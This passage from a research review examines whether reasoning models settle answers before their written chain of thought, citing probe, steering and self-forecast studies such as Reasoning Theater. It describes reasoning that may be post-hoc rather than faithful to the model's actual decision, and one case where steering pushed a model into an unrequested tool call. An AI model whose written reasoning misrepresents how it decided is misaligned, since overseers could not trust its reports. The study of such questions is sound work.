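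Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether these internal values affect the decision by shifting them towards the average for the opposite choice. The strongest shifts reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions in runs with reasoning, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally declined, but after the shift its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

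The early signal therefore influences the choice, but the probe's score doesn't show how much the model had already decided. A request and a list of tools often make the right action obvious, so a predictor that read only the text might do nearly as well as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to identify which of five kinds of situation a model faced. The probe's accuracy was 50.6 percent before the reasoning and 33.5 percent at the end of it, compared with about 29 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The paper attributes the early success mainly to the model's understanding of the input.

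Probes can also rely on irrelevant clues. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) guards against one such clue by randomizing whether "yes" is option A or B, so a probe has to detect the answer rather than its letter.

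### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether early answers depend on how hard the question is. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and predicted the final answer at each stage of the reasoning in three ways. They used a probe that combined internal values from the text so far, interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and used a separate model to check whether the reasoning had indicated an answer yet.

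On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the interruption were highly accurate from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. So much of the early predictability comes from easy questions. Outsiders can also predict a capable model's answers to easy questions more easily, because it will usually get them right.

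The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, compared with 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same easy questions, the probe could predict large models' answers early, but its accuracy started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

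Even late in the reasoning, a successful probe may be detecting the next word instead of a settled decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token beforehand.

### What a self-forecast costs

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) says that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same computation or less. The paper tests this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is (the inverse of β for a softmax agent). Four models wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and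 "low" when asked for a factual one, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

Having a model predict its own one-word answer saves little or no computation, even when the prediction is right. If the model predicts the answer's second letter by working out the answer internally and then finding the letter, it does about as much work as it would to answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply run the model instead.

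A probe can save more computation when the model reasons at length. If the reasoning takes 5,000 tokens, a probe that works before the first token avoids about 5,000 passes through the model. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe's confidence was high enough, which reduced the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on the easy questions and 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. But training a probe requires many completed runs, and anyone with access to the model's internal values can use the probe with as little computation as the model's developer.

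Asking a model about its own tendencies takes little compute but isn't very informative. Running it 100 times in the relevant situation would estimate how often it behaves a certain way, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points if the runs are independent. This is practical for short answers but takes a lot of compute for long tasks with tools, where developers would most like a forecast. If someone has already measured similar models on the same task, using their average behaviour as a guide takes less compute. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, that average was usually a better guide than the model's own forecast.
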